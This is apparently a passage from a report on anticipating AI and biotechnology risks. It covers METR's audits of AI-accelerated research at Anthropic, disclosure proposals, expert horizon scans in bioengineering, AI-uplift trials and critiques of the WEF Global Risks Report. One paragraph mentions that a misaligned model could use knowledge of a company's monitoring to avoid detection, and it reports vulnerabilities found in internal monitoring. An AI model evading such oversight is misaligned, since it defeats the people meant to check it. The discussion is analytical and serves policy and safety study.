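The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced these decisions.

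A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. Companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave, so the results from those that stay may make the industry look safer than it is. METR could largely fix this by naming the participants at the start, although some might then refuse to join. That would still be better, because readers would at least learn something from a public refusal.

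In a later study, METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw performance data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates from different analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

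METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. This time METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew they were taking much of the assessment on trust.

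The same access revealed a small but important difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

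A factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. A reader of the public version would probably have thought the company was further from that factor than its own estimate indicated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. The review also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

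Companies can also rewrite their thresholds, which makes them less reliable as an alarm. Bello notes that in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons on a very literal reading, although the company did not think the model posed the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. The change may have been sensible, but a scanner should save the old wording and keep checking new models against it.

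### Compulsory disclosure

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed list of what to ask for. The list includes how internal models compare with public ones, how long the internal models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would also report test scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

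Companies can reasonably object that some of this would expose trade secrets. Rivals could infer from a sudden shift of computing power that a new training run had begun, and might speed up their own work in response. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing rough summaries and giving the details only to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality.

The objection is weak for rough figures, because companies already publish some. OpenAI disclosed that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every human working day. If every developer published that figure each quarter, outsiders could track the automation of AI research over time instead of relying on whichever company chose to promote its progress. The objection is much stronger for the detailed evidence that Anthropic redacted, since publishing it could speed up the progress that worries people.

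Security is a better reason for keeping some details private. Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use a description of a company's monitoring to avoid detection. But complete secrecy leaves weaknesses in place. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Vetted testers can find such weaknesses without publishing instructions for exploiting them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to an employee's.

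Patel's proposal goes much further. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available throughout that period, so no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Brinton similarly proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research.

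The obvious objection is that a public model with the abilities of Mythos Preview could help criminals break into computers. Patel replies that companies could take as long as they needed to build safeguards first. He argues that if a company can't make a model safe for the public, it shouldn't trust that model to build a stronger one. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, and a spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

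The dispute depends on whether public and internal use need the same protections. Patel thinks the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. This is convincing for a model that misbehaves on its own, because it could do more damage with access to the company's code and training runs, but less convincing for misuse by people. A public service needs defences against strangers who try thousands of ways to get help with a weapon, while a company can identify its staff and limit their access. A model without those defences could therefore be unsafe to release but still reasonably safe for supervised research.

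Enforcement would also be difficult. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can retrain and adjust internal systems continuously, without distinct versions. A regulator would have to decide when an adjusted model became a new one that needed its own 90 days in public. Staff could also do a lot of useful research while officially only testing a model.

For early warning, a much lighter rule would provide most of the benefit. It could give a developer one week to announce that its staff were using a model clearly stronger than its public ones, with the date, the areas of improvement and any warning threshold the model might have crossed. The announcement might encourage rivals to race or thieves to try to steal the model, but it would not reveal how to build it. For Mythos Preview, such a rule would have cut the wait from six weeks to one. At the current pace of progress, the best model outsiders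 knew about would then have been at most about 5 per cent below the current level, instead of about 23 per cent, although they would still have had to take the company's word for what the model could do.

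## Running an expert scan of bioengineering and AI

Some hazards do not appear in any data because they are still only ideas that a few specialists have considered, so a scanning team has to ask those specialists. The most widely copied procedure for doing this comes from conservation science. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) describes this family of methods. Conservationists have used the procedure for a global scan every year since 2010, according to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*. In Sutherland's procedure, a few dozen people supply a list of issues, investigate them and judge them twice, whereas respondents to a large perception survey rate a ready-made list once.

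### The procedure

In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) applied horizon scanning to bioengineering. Each of the 27 participants asked colleagues for ideas and submitted two to five short summaries. The organisers sent round an example to show how specific an issue should be. Dual-use research, which can both help and harm people, was too broad. A single meeting about a pause on one kind of dual-use experiment was too narrow, while changes in the rules for those experiments were about right. Broad topics tend to score well because they contain many smaller issues, but they are too vague to guide a decision.

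Once the organisers had merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. Participants scored them privately from 1 to 1,000, without knowing who had proposed what. The score combined plausibility, novelty and possible effect on society over roughly 20 years. Participants also marked which issues they had already heard of. After giving everyone a chance to save an issue that was about to be removed, the organisers cut the list to 34.

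Each participant then investigated three or four issues, generally ones outside their own field that others had submitted. Two or three people with no stake in each issue had therefore read the evidence on it. The group met in Cambridge in November 2016, discussed the issues one by one and scored them privately again. The 20 highest-scoring issues became the final list, with small changes. For example, participants voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they thought fell outside bioengineering.

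### Why raw scores mislead

People use a 1,000-point scale very differently. Suppose expert A spreads scores widely and expert B keeps them close together.

| | Cloud laboratories | Gene drives | Edible vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 900 | 500 | 100 |
| B's score | 600 | 680 | 640 |
| Average score | 750 | 590 | 370 |
| A's standardised score | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| B's standardised score | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
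| Average standardised score | 0 | 0.61 | −0.61 |

Averaging the raw scores reproduces A's order, even though B put cloud laboratories last. A's scores are spread ten times as widely as B's, so B has almost no influence. To correct this, organisers convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the expert's own average and dividing by that expert's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Gene drives, A's second choice and B's favourite, now come first. Averaging the experts' ranks gives the same order.

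Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, so 900, 880 and 100 look evenly spaced. Z-scores keep the gaps, but a participant can exploit this to give a favourite issue more weight. With 70 issues, someone who spreads their scores evenly along the scale gives their favourite a z-score of about 1.7. Someone who gives it 1,000 and all the others the same low score raises its z-score to 8.3, nearly five times as much weight. Ranks are therefore the better choice for a team that suspects lobbying.

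Neither method makes experts agree. In the first round of the 2017 scan, the median rank correlation between pairs of participants was 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The overall agreement was certainly greater than chance but small, though Wintle and colleagues call it substantial.

Averaging many people helps. If *r* is the typical correlation between two people, the average rankings of two similar panels of *k* people should have a correlation of about

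*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Wintle and colleagues analysed 210 pairs, which implies 21 participants and gives about 0.7. With ten participants, the figure would be 0.55. A second panel would probably agree on much of the list but choose different issues near the cut-off. Wintle and colleagues sensibly published their 20 issues unranked.

### The two bioengineering scans

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, repeated the exercise with a more international group, half of whom were new.

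| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, all based in the UK or US | 38, from 14 countries on six continents |
| Long list, short list, final list | 70, 34, 20 | 83, 41, 20 |
| Criteria | Plausible, novel, large effect on society | The same |
| Issues involving AI or automation | Automated design and testing of organisms; security of automated laboratories | Cloud laboratories; protein design with machine learning; human genomics combined with computing |

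The 2020 organisers secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Anyone who had proposed an issue had to stay silent until three other people had spoken about it.

Four of the nine speculative proposals reached the final list. Kemp and colleagues compare that with the average participant, who got about half an issue through, but the two people who made these proposals also submitted more than most. Of their proposals, 44 per cent succeeded, against about 22 per cent of the rest. That is still a good result, though it comes from only nine proposals. The nine were hardly more novel than average, since 68 per cent of participants had heard of them, compared with 70 per cent for the average issue.

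Eleven of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 before the workshop. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. Some of the movement must have another cause, because 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop and a smaller group gave the second scores. Discussion can also change people's minds without improving their judgment. To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the smaller group, organisers could recalculate the first round using only the scores of people who attended.

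### Three issues checked against later events

The 2020 panel put protein design among the issues most relevant within five years. Four years later, researchers in the field shared a Nobel Prize. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, includes an example that goes well beyond single proteins. Researchers used Evo, an AI model trained on DNA, to design 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. AI agents can now do some design work by themselves, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. The panel was right about protein design, although machine learning had already improved the prediction of protein structures before the panel met.

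Cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots run the experiments, appeared in both scans. The 2017 panel worried that someone might tamper with DNA sequences so that a laboratory unknowingly made a harmful organism. The 2020 panel added that a laboratory might not ask why a customer wanted an experiment. That panel also expected cloud laboratories to become increasingly common within five years, but Teran's experts said in late 2025 that laboratory robots were still not widespread and usually needed a person's help.

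The software has moved faster. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions for an Opentrons robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. The 2017 scan mentioned the same brand of robot, but in an entry on who owns biotechnology, an issue it placed more than ten years away. The panel knew about the equipment but did not connect it with the risk.

Neither final list includes benchtop DNA synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The 2017 scan came closest, with an issue about ordering DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences, but a buyer with a benchtop machine doesn't need to place an order. By 2024 the US government's screening framework covered makers of these machines. A final list doesn't show whether nobody thought of an issue or the panel voted it down. Kemp and colleagues published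 their anonymised score sheets, so outsiders can check.

### Newer scans of AI and biology

NTI now publishes a scan of AI and biology about every six months. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, 10 to 20 experts contribute to each edition, some return for the next, and a working group reviews the draft. For the winter edition, published in March 2026, Teran spoke to 21 experts and based her predictions on their views. She expected that within 6 to 18 months AI agents would work much better with biological software, and automated systems would begin designing, testing and refining proteins in a loop. She expected language models to run biological work at least as well as human experts within two to five years.

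She also reported where the experts disagreed. Some thought models like Evo were revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. An average score would have hidden that split, so interviews are a useful addition to scoring. But interviews give the author much more influence over the result, which readers can't recalculate.

The spring edition followed in May. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) found "steady, incremental progress" in the tools and more important changes in policy, including a US bill to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Teran adds that screening for known sequences may miss AI-designed ones that match nothing on a watch list. She concludes that the trends from the first scan are mostly continuing as expected, but two months is too short to test predictions about the next few years.

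Other groups have used different formats. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues ran two surveys and two workshops on biological weapons with 13 experts for *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* (2026). They accepted a "tendential consensus", their term for agreement short of unanimity. RAND worked with NTI to bring together about 25 experts in Paris in 2025 for its *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable held with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

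These exercises draw on a small community. NTI was involved in both its own scans and the RAND workshop, and 19 of the 38 participants in the 2020 bioengineering scan had also taken part in 2017. If the same hazard appears in all of these exercises, that is much weaker confirmation than it seems.

### The mirror life warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life, which means organisms made from mirror-image molecules. The EU-funded SAEGE scan listed mirror life 22 months later. The scientists supported their warning with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and argued that nobody should make them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had worked towards making mirror cells before the warning.

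Neither bioengineering list includes mirror life. Wintle and colleagues left out subjects they considered too improbable, difficult or distant, such as xenobiology, the engineering of life with unfamiliar chemistry. They recognised that these same qualities can make a subject a good issue for horizon scanning.

Averaging scores also pushes this kind of hazard down the ranking. If three of 27 participants understand the danger and give it a z-score of 3, while the other 24 give it −0.2, its average is only 0.16. An issue that everyone finds mildly interesting, at 0.5, would rank well above it. Discussions in the 2020 workshop usually lasted ten minutes, which may be too short for three people to explain how immune systems recognise molecules. Organisers could reduce the problem by publishing the issues that divided the panel most and commissioning a longer study of one or two.

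Nobody keeps a list of alarms that specialists raised and later dropped, so this doesn't prove that specialists acting alone give better warnings than panels.

### What happened when researchers tested novices

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities. Test results seemed to justify the experts' concern. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, although answering questions is different from helping a beginner work in a laboratory.

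Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted five tasks representing parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was a standard laboratory tool.

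The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

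Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. That would have meant about 21 successes with AI and nine without, but the actual numbers were four and five. They greatly overestimated what novices could do. But their prediction also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial can't rule out because so few people finished. On the main measure, the data are compatible with the AI group's success rate being anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times it. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

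AI helped far more with work on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could give. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong's trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

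The models in Hong's trial are now well over a year old, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before it ended. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back when choosing DNA fragments. Agents and laboratory robots could also matter more than better answers, since a novice who can send work to a machine needs less manual skill. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial that would settle either question.

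Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test in which the company asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either its Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The test involved no laboratory work, and one result was a significant outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a sample this small can easily miss a real effect. Comparing two models can show which helps more, but measuring how much either helps requires a group without AI.

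GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months and building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. That schedule would suit a scanning team, which could use each result to update its panel. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants' forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results. They also saw one another's forecasts, so some of the convergence may have been conformity. A scanning team could test for this by showing half its panel only the results.

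### Choosing the participants

Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that their panel included no one from China, where much bioengineering takes place and unpublished work is hard for outsiders to find. The 2020 scan recruited more widely, but its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia could not attend the workshop. They helped choose the short list but had no vote on the final one, which remote voting could easily have fixed.

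Both panels left out most of the officials who would have to act. Wintle and colleagues did this deliberately to keep the group close to research. Their choice is reasonable as long as the later exercise they suggested with policymakers takes place.

The people who know a technology best often earn money from it, which can create conflicts of interest. In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, one of 18 experts withdrew as an author because of such a conflict, but had already taken part in the full study. The paper states that this did not affect the results. Organisers should collect declarations of interest before the first round of scoring and let participants sit out votes on issues where they have a conflict.

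Experts still have an advantage over software. According to the South African scan, they know about work that is not yet online and can describe an issue before it has a name to search for. A team could run both an expert panel and a software search, and ask the panel to explain anything that only the software found.

### Publishing dangerous ideas

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. Horizon scans of biology are particularly likely to produce such information because they collect specialists' ideas, check them for plausibility and pick out the most consequential. An attacker can learn from a published list which of many possible projects experts take seriously, even if the list contains no technical instructions.

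Secrecy also has drawbacks, because laboratories and DNA suppliers can't prepare for a hazard that nobody tells them about. Publication made sense for mirror life because no one could make it yet, and some researchers were moving towards it without understanding the danger. The case for publishing is much weaker when an attacker could act immediately but defenders would need time.

Organisers can have someone independent make that decision. Hong and colleagues asked a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing their trial and to authorise it. Two funders had representatives on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models and might welcome a reassuring result. Registering the main measure in advance made it harder for anyone to change the finding, but a board without funders' representatives would have been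 better.

Researchers can also release a finding in stages. When a team led by Microsoft found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software that screens DNA orders, it told the screening companies first and worked with them on a fix. It published in October 2025 and placed the sensitive data with an organisation that vets each access request. A scan could likewise publish a summary of each issue and provide a restricted annex for the people who can act on it.

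The scan also needs safeguards before publication. In the standard procedure, every participant receives every submission, so a dangerous idea could reach dozens of inboxes before anyone has reviewed it. One vetted organiser should read submissions first and remove details that the panel doesn't need for scoring.

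## Ranking risks by survey in the Global Risks Report

The bioengineering scans relied on a few dozen experts, while the World Economic Forum surveys more than a thousand people for its *Global Risks Report*. It has published the report every year since 2006, and the rankings get press coverage. AI has its own entry and also affects the entry for misinformation and disinformation, which ranked first among risks over the next two years in the 2024 and 2025 reports.

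### How the Forum builds its ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks that the Forum chose in advance, from inflation to infectious diseases. Respondents score the severity of each from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Severity means the damage to people, the economy or natural resources worldwide. The Forum ranks the risks by the simple average of their scores. Respondents can nominate a missing risk, but other respondents don't score it, so it can't appear in that year's ranking.

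According to the World Economic Forum's notes on method, it received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302. It dropped duplicates, responses completed in under two minutes, and those that gave only personal details. Only 1,105 people scored the severity of at least one risk, so the severity rankings draw on fewer people than the "over 1,300" experts cited in the report. The two-minute minimum is also a weak filter. Scoring every risk over both periods takes 66 answers, and someone who spent less than two seconds on each could still pass.

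Business people made up 38 per cent of the sample, academics 24 per cent and government officials 10 per cent. All respondents' answers count equally on every subject, so a water supply specialist has as much influence on AI's score as someone who tests AI models.

Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose respondents score two invented AI risks.

| | Chatbots give customers bad advice | An AI system escapes its developer's control |
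|---|---|---|
| Half of respondents | 4 | 1 |
| The other half | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3 |

The two risks tie, even though everyone expects moderate harm from the first, while half the respondents dismiss the second and half expect a catastrophe. A government would want to know why people disagree about the second risk, since one half may know something the other doesn't. Headlines mostly report the ranks, although the Forum prints the full spread of scores for geoeconomic confrontation, which is the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals.

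Small differences in rank, such as a single place, may also be due to chance. The 33 two-year averages lie within about three points of each other, so neighbouring risks are less than 0.1 apart on average. If the scores for a typical risk have a standard deviation of 1.5, an average from 1,105 people has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way (1.96 × 1.5 / √1,105), which is about the size of that gap.

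The scores measure severity, not likelihood, so a terrible but very improbable event can outrank a moderate one that is almost certain. Anyone deciding how much to spend on a risk needs to know both. But respondents probably allow for likelihood without being asked to. A pandemic next year would do about as much damage as one in 2034, so if people scored severity alone, its two-year and ten-year scores should be almost the same. When a risk scores much higher over ten years than over two, many respondents have probably considered when it might happen, but nobody knows how much this affected their scores.

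### AI's place in the ranking

AI ranked 8th, 30th and 5th in the 2026 edition, depending on the question. It ranked 8th on a separate question that asked people to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, although only 4 per cent, or about 50 people, chose "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Counting first choices favours a risk that a few people fear above everything else, while averaging favours one that worries almost everyone a little, so AI can rank high on the first measure and low on the second.

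AI ranks 30th for severity over two years and 5th for severity over ten, both in the same survey. The report calls this the largest rise in ranking "over time", which is easy to misread as a change from one year's survey to the next. *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, a CNBC story by Brewer and Handley, reported that AI had moved from 30th "as of last year" to fifth in the latest rankings. AI's ranking changed very little from year to year.

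| Edition | AI, two years | AI, ten years | Misinformation, two years | Misinformation, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th | 2nd | 4th |

A risk can keep the same rank while concern about it grows, if concern about the other risks grows equally. The 2026 edition is also already dated on AI. Its respondents had finished the survey by late September 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview existed and before the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026.

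The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may think the harm is still distant, or they may see AI as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the ranking may understate concern about AI, because it doesn't combine AI-related worries that are scored under different risks. Someone worried about AI-assisted hacking may give a high score to "cyber insecurity" (6th over two years) and a low one to AI, and someone worried about automation may do the same with unemployment (13th).

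The survey also leaves a gap between its two-year and ten-year horizons. A hazard that people expect in four years should rank low on the two-year list and high on the ten-year list, as AI does. AI's 30th place on the two-year list should therefore give little comfort to an agency that needs three years to make a rule.

### Does misinformation deserve its place?

Misinformation ranked 16th on the two-year list in 2023 and first a year later. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing*, which introduced the 2024 edition, linked the change to generative AI. Almost three billion people were due to vote over the following two years, and the report warned that misinformation "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies".

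Studies of the 2024 elections found little disruption from AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that year and found that half involved no attempt to deceive, and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that any changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, but its finding is consistent with the other two.

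Romania is the strongest example in the Forum's favor. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after a little-known candidate won with the help of a TikTok campaign. Romanian intelligence described coordinated accounts and paid influencers, so the case supports the Forum's warning about elections much better than it supports the emphasis on AI.

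Newer studies have directly tested how chatbots affect voters. Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points.

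Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people. In conversations about British policy that typically lasted 14 minutes, AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations. When the researchers limited AI to writing messages as long and as fast as a human would, it did no better than coached debaters.

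AI's advantage therefore seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The most worrying result for misinformation is that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were very bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop is reassuring about lasting changes in opinion but less so about elections, because a campaign can time its messages for the last week. A campaign's bigger obstacle is getting people to spend 14 minutes discussing politics with its chatbot.

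A chatbot that people already use could avoid that obstacle by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 people to use it. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a fuller, three-question scale, the effect was tiny but statistically significant. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

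One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. But low exposure is only part of the explanation. If the whole effect came from the 60 per cent who did see a mention, the effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade far less than a proper argument.

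Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their result is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics on a chosen subject. But if the 1-point estimate is right, it would change the margin in a referendum by two points, which could decide a close one. That would require nearly every voter to use the company's chatbot as often as the participants, who were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. The experiment tested slanted arguments about one policy, not false news or faked videos.

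Critics of the alarm about misinformation had predicted much of this. In October 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that AI would add little because the internet already contained more misinformation than people wanted to read. But in June 2024 Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued in *Nature* that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than many people think. False claims of fraud in the 2020 US election helped cause the attack on the Capitol, and an experiment with one chatbot conversation could not measure that kind of harm.

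The Forum defends the ranking by arguing that misinformation deepens social divisions and weakens responses to other crises. Election studies can't test that claim. It is a good reason to take misinformation seriously, but a weaker reason to rank it first. The Forum asks separately which risks set off others, and respondents named inequality as the most connected risk, yet inequality ranked only 7th for severity over two years. Wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan also killed far more people during the two years the 2024 list covered than anyone has attributed to misinformation. Ranking misinformation first therefore looks wrong in hindsight, though a place in the top ten is easy to defend.

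### The record on pandemics and other shocks

COVID-19 is the best-known test of earlier editions. The World Economic Forum's *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021) claims 15 years of warnings about pandemics, but they did not consistently rank among the top risks. Knutson's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (2020) reports that pandemics were in the top five by impact in 2007 and 2008. According to StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk*, infectious disease rose to second by impact in 2015, following the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A year later it was no longer among the top risks.

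The World Economic Forum published *The Global Risks Report 2020* on 15 January 2020, eight days before China locked down Wuhan. Survey respondents still rated likelihood and impact separately, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Infectious diseases ranked 10th of 30 for impact and missed the top ten for likelihood. Dunn (2021), in *From a disillusioned youth precariat to state collapse*, wrote that a pandemic "didn't even make the top 10", which is true only of likelihood. *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change*, published by Down To Earth, reports that they ranked first for impact in the 2021 edition. By 2026 they had dropped to 27th for severity over the next two years, though the comparison is rough because the method had changed.

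The Forum's president, Børge Brende, argues convincingly in the World Economic Forum's *COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* (2020) that people feel most threatened by what seems closest, even when a survey asks them to think ten years ahead. If he is right, the ranking is a poor leading indicator because it mostly reflects what has just happened. The rise of geoeconomic confrontation from ninth to first in 2026, after a year of tariff disputes, fits this pattern.

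Emilio Granados Franco, the lead author of the 2020 report, defended its record to Knutson by pointing to the written chapters. The 2016 edition had warned that Ebola would not be the last pandemic. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) lists other warnings, about antimicrobial resistance in 2013, biological threats in 2019 and overstretched health systems in 2020. The chapters did better than the ranking. But a report that discusses dozens of dangers every year will have mentioned almost any disaster that follows, so its recall will look good. Readers in January 2020 could not have known that the chapter on health systems was the one to act on.

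The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* traces how each risk's ten-year rank changed over the report's first 20 editions but doesn't check the ranks against events. Asset bubbles ranked near the top during the 2008 financial crisis and just after it, then fell sharply once the economy recovered. Environmental risks rose steadily, with biodiversity loss climbing from 37th in 2009 to second in 2025.

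Technological risks were among the most volatile, partly because the Forum kept changing the list. The 2006 list included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields. The Forum treats this volatility as a sign that the next surprises may come from technology. The volatility is also a reason to distrust the AI rankings in particular, since respondents have had less time to form settled views about AI than about drought.

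The preprint *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* compares the likelihood ratings in the 2006 to 2024 editions with historical shocks. The two did not match in most categories of risk. The preprint also reports that, compared with the survey answers, the written reports overemphasise economic concerns and give too little space to environmental and social ones.

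The Forum could reply that its report "does not offer predictions", as the 2026 preface puts it. *Global risks, climate change and COVID-19*, a critical blog post, similarly argues that a survey of perceptions won't reflect how likely an event is. Some mismatch is also expected, because a ten-year risk may take ten years to arrive and a good warning may prevent the harm. But the same preface says the report helps leaders focus on emerging challenges, and a ranking can only do that if it contains some information about what is coming. A fair minimum standard would be to do better than a simple rule, such as ranking risks by the damage they did last year.

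### The UN report and the survey of business leaders

Two other large surveys produced very different results on AI. The *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) used data from 2024. Alongside its main survey, the Forum runs the Executive Opinion Survey, in which it asks business leaders about their own countries.

| | Global Risks Report 2026 | UN report | Executive Opinion Survey 2025 |
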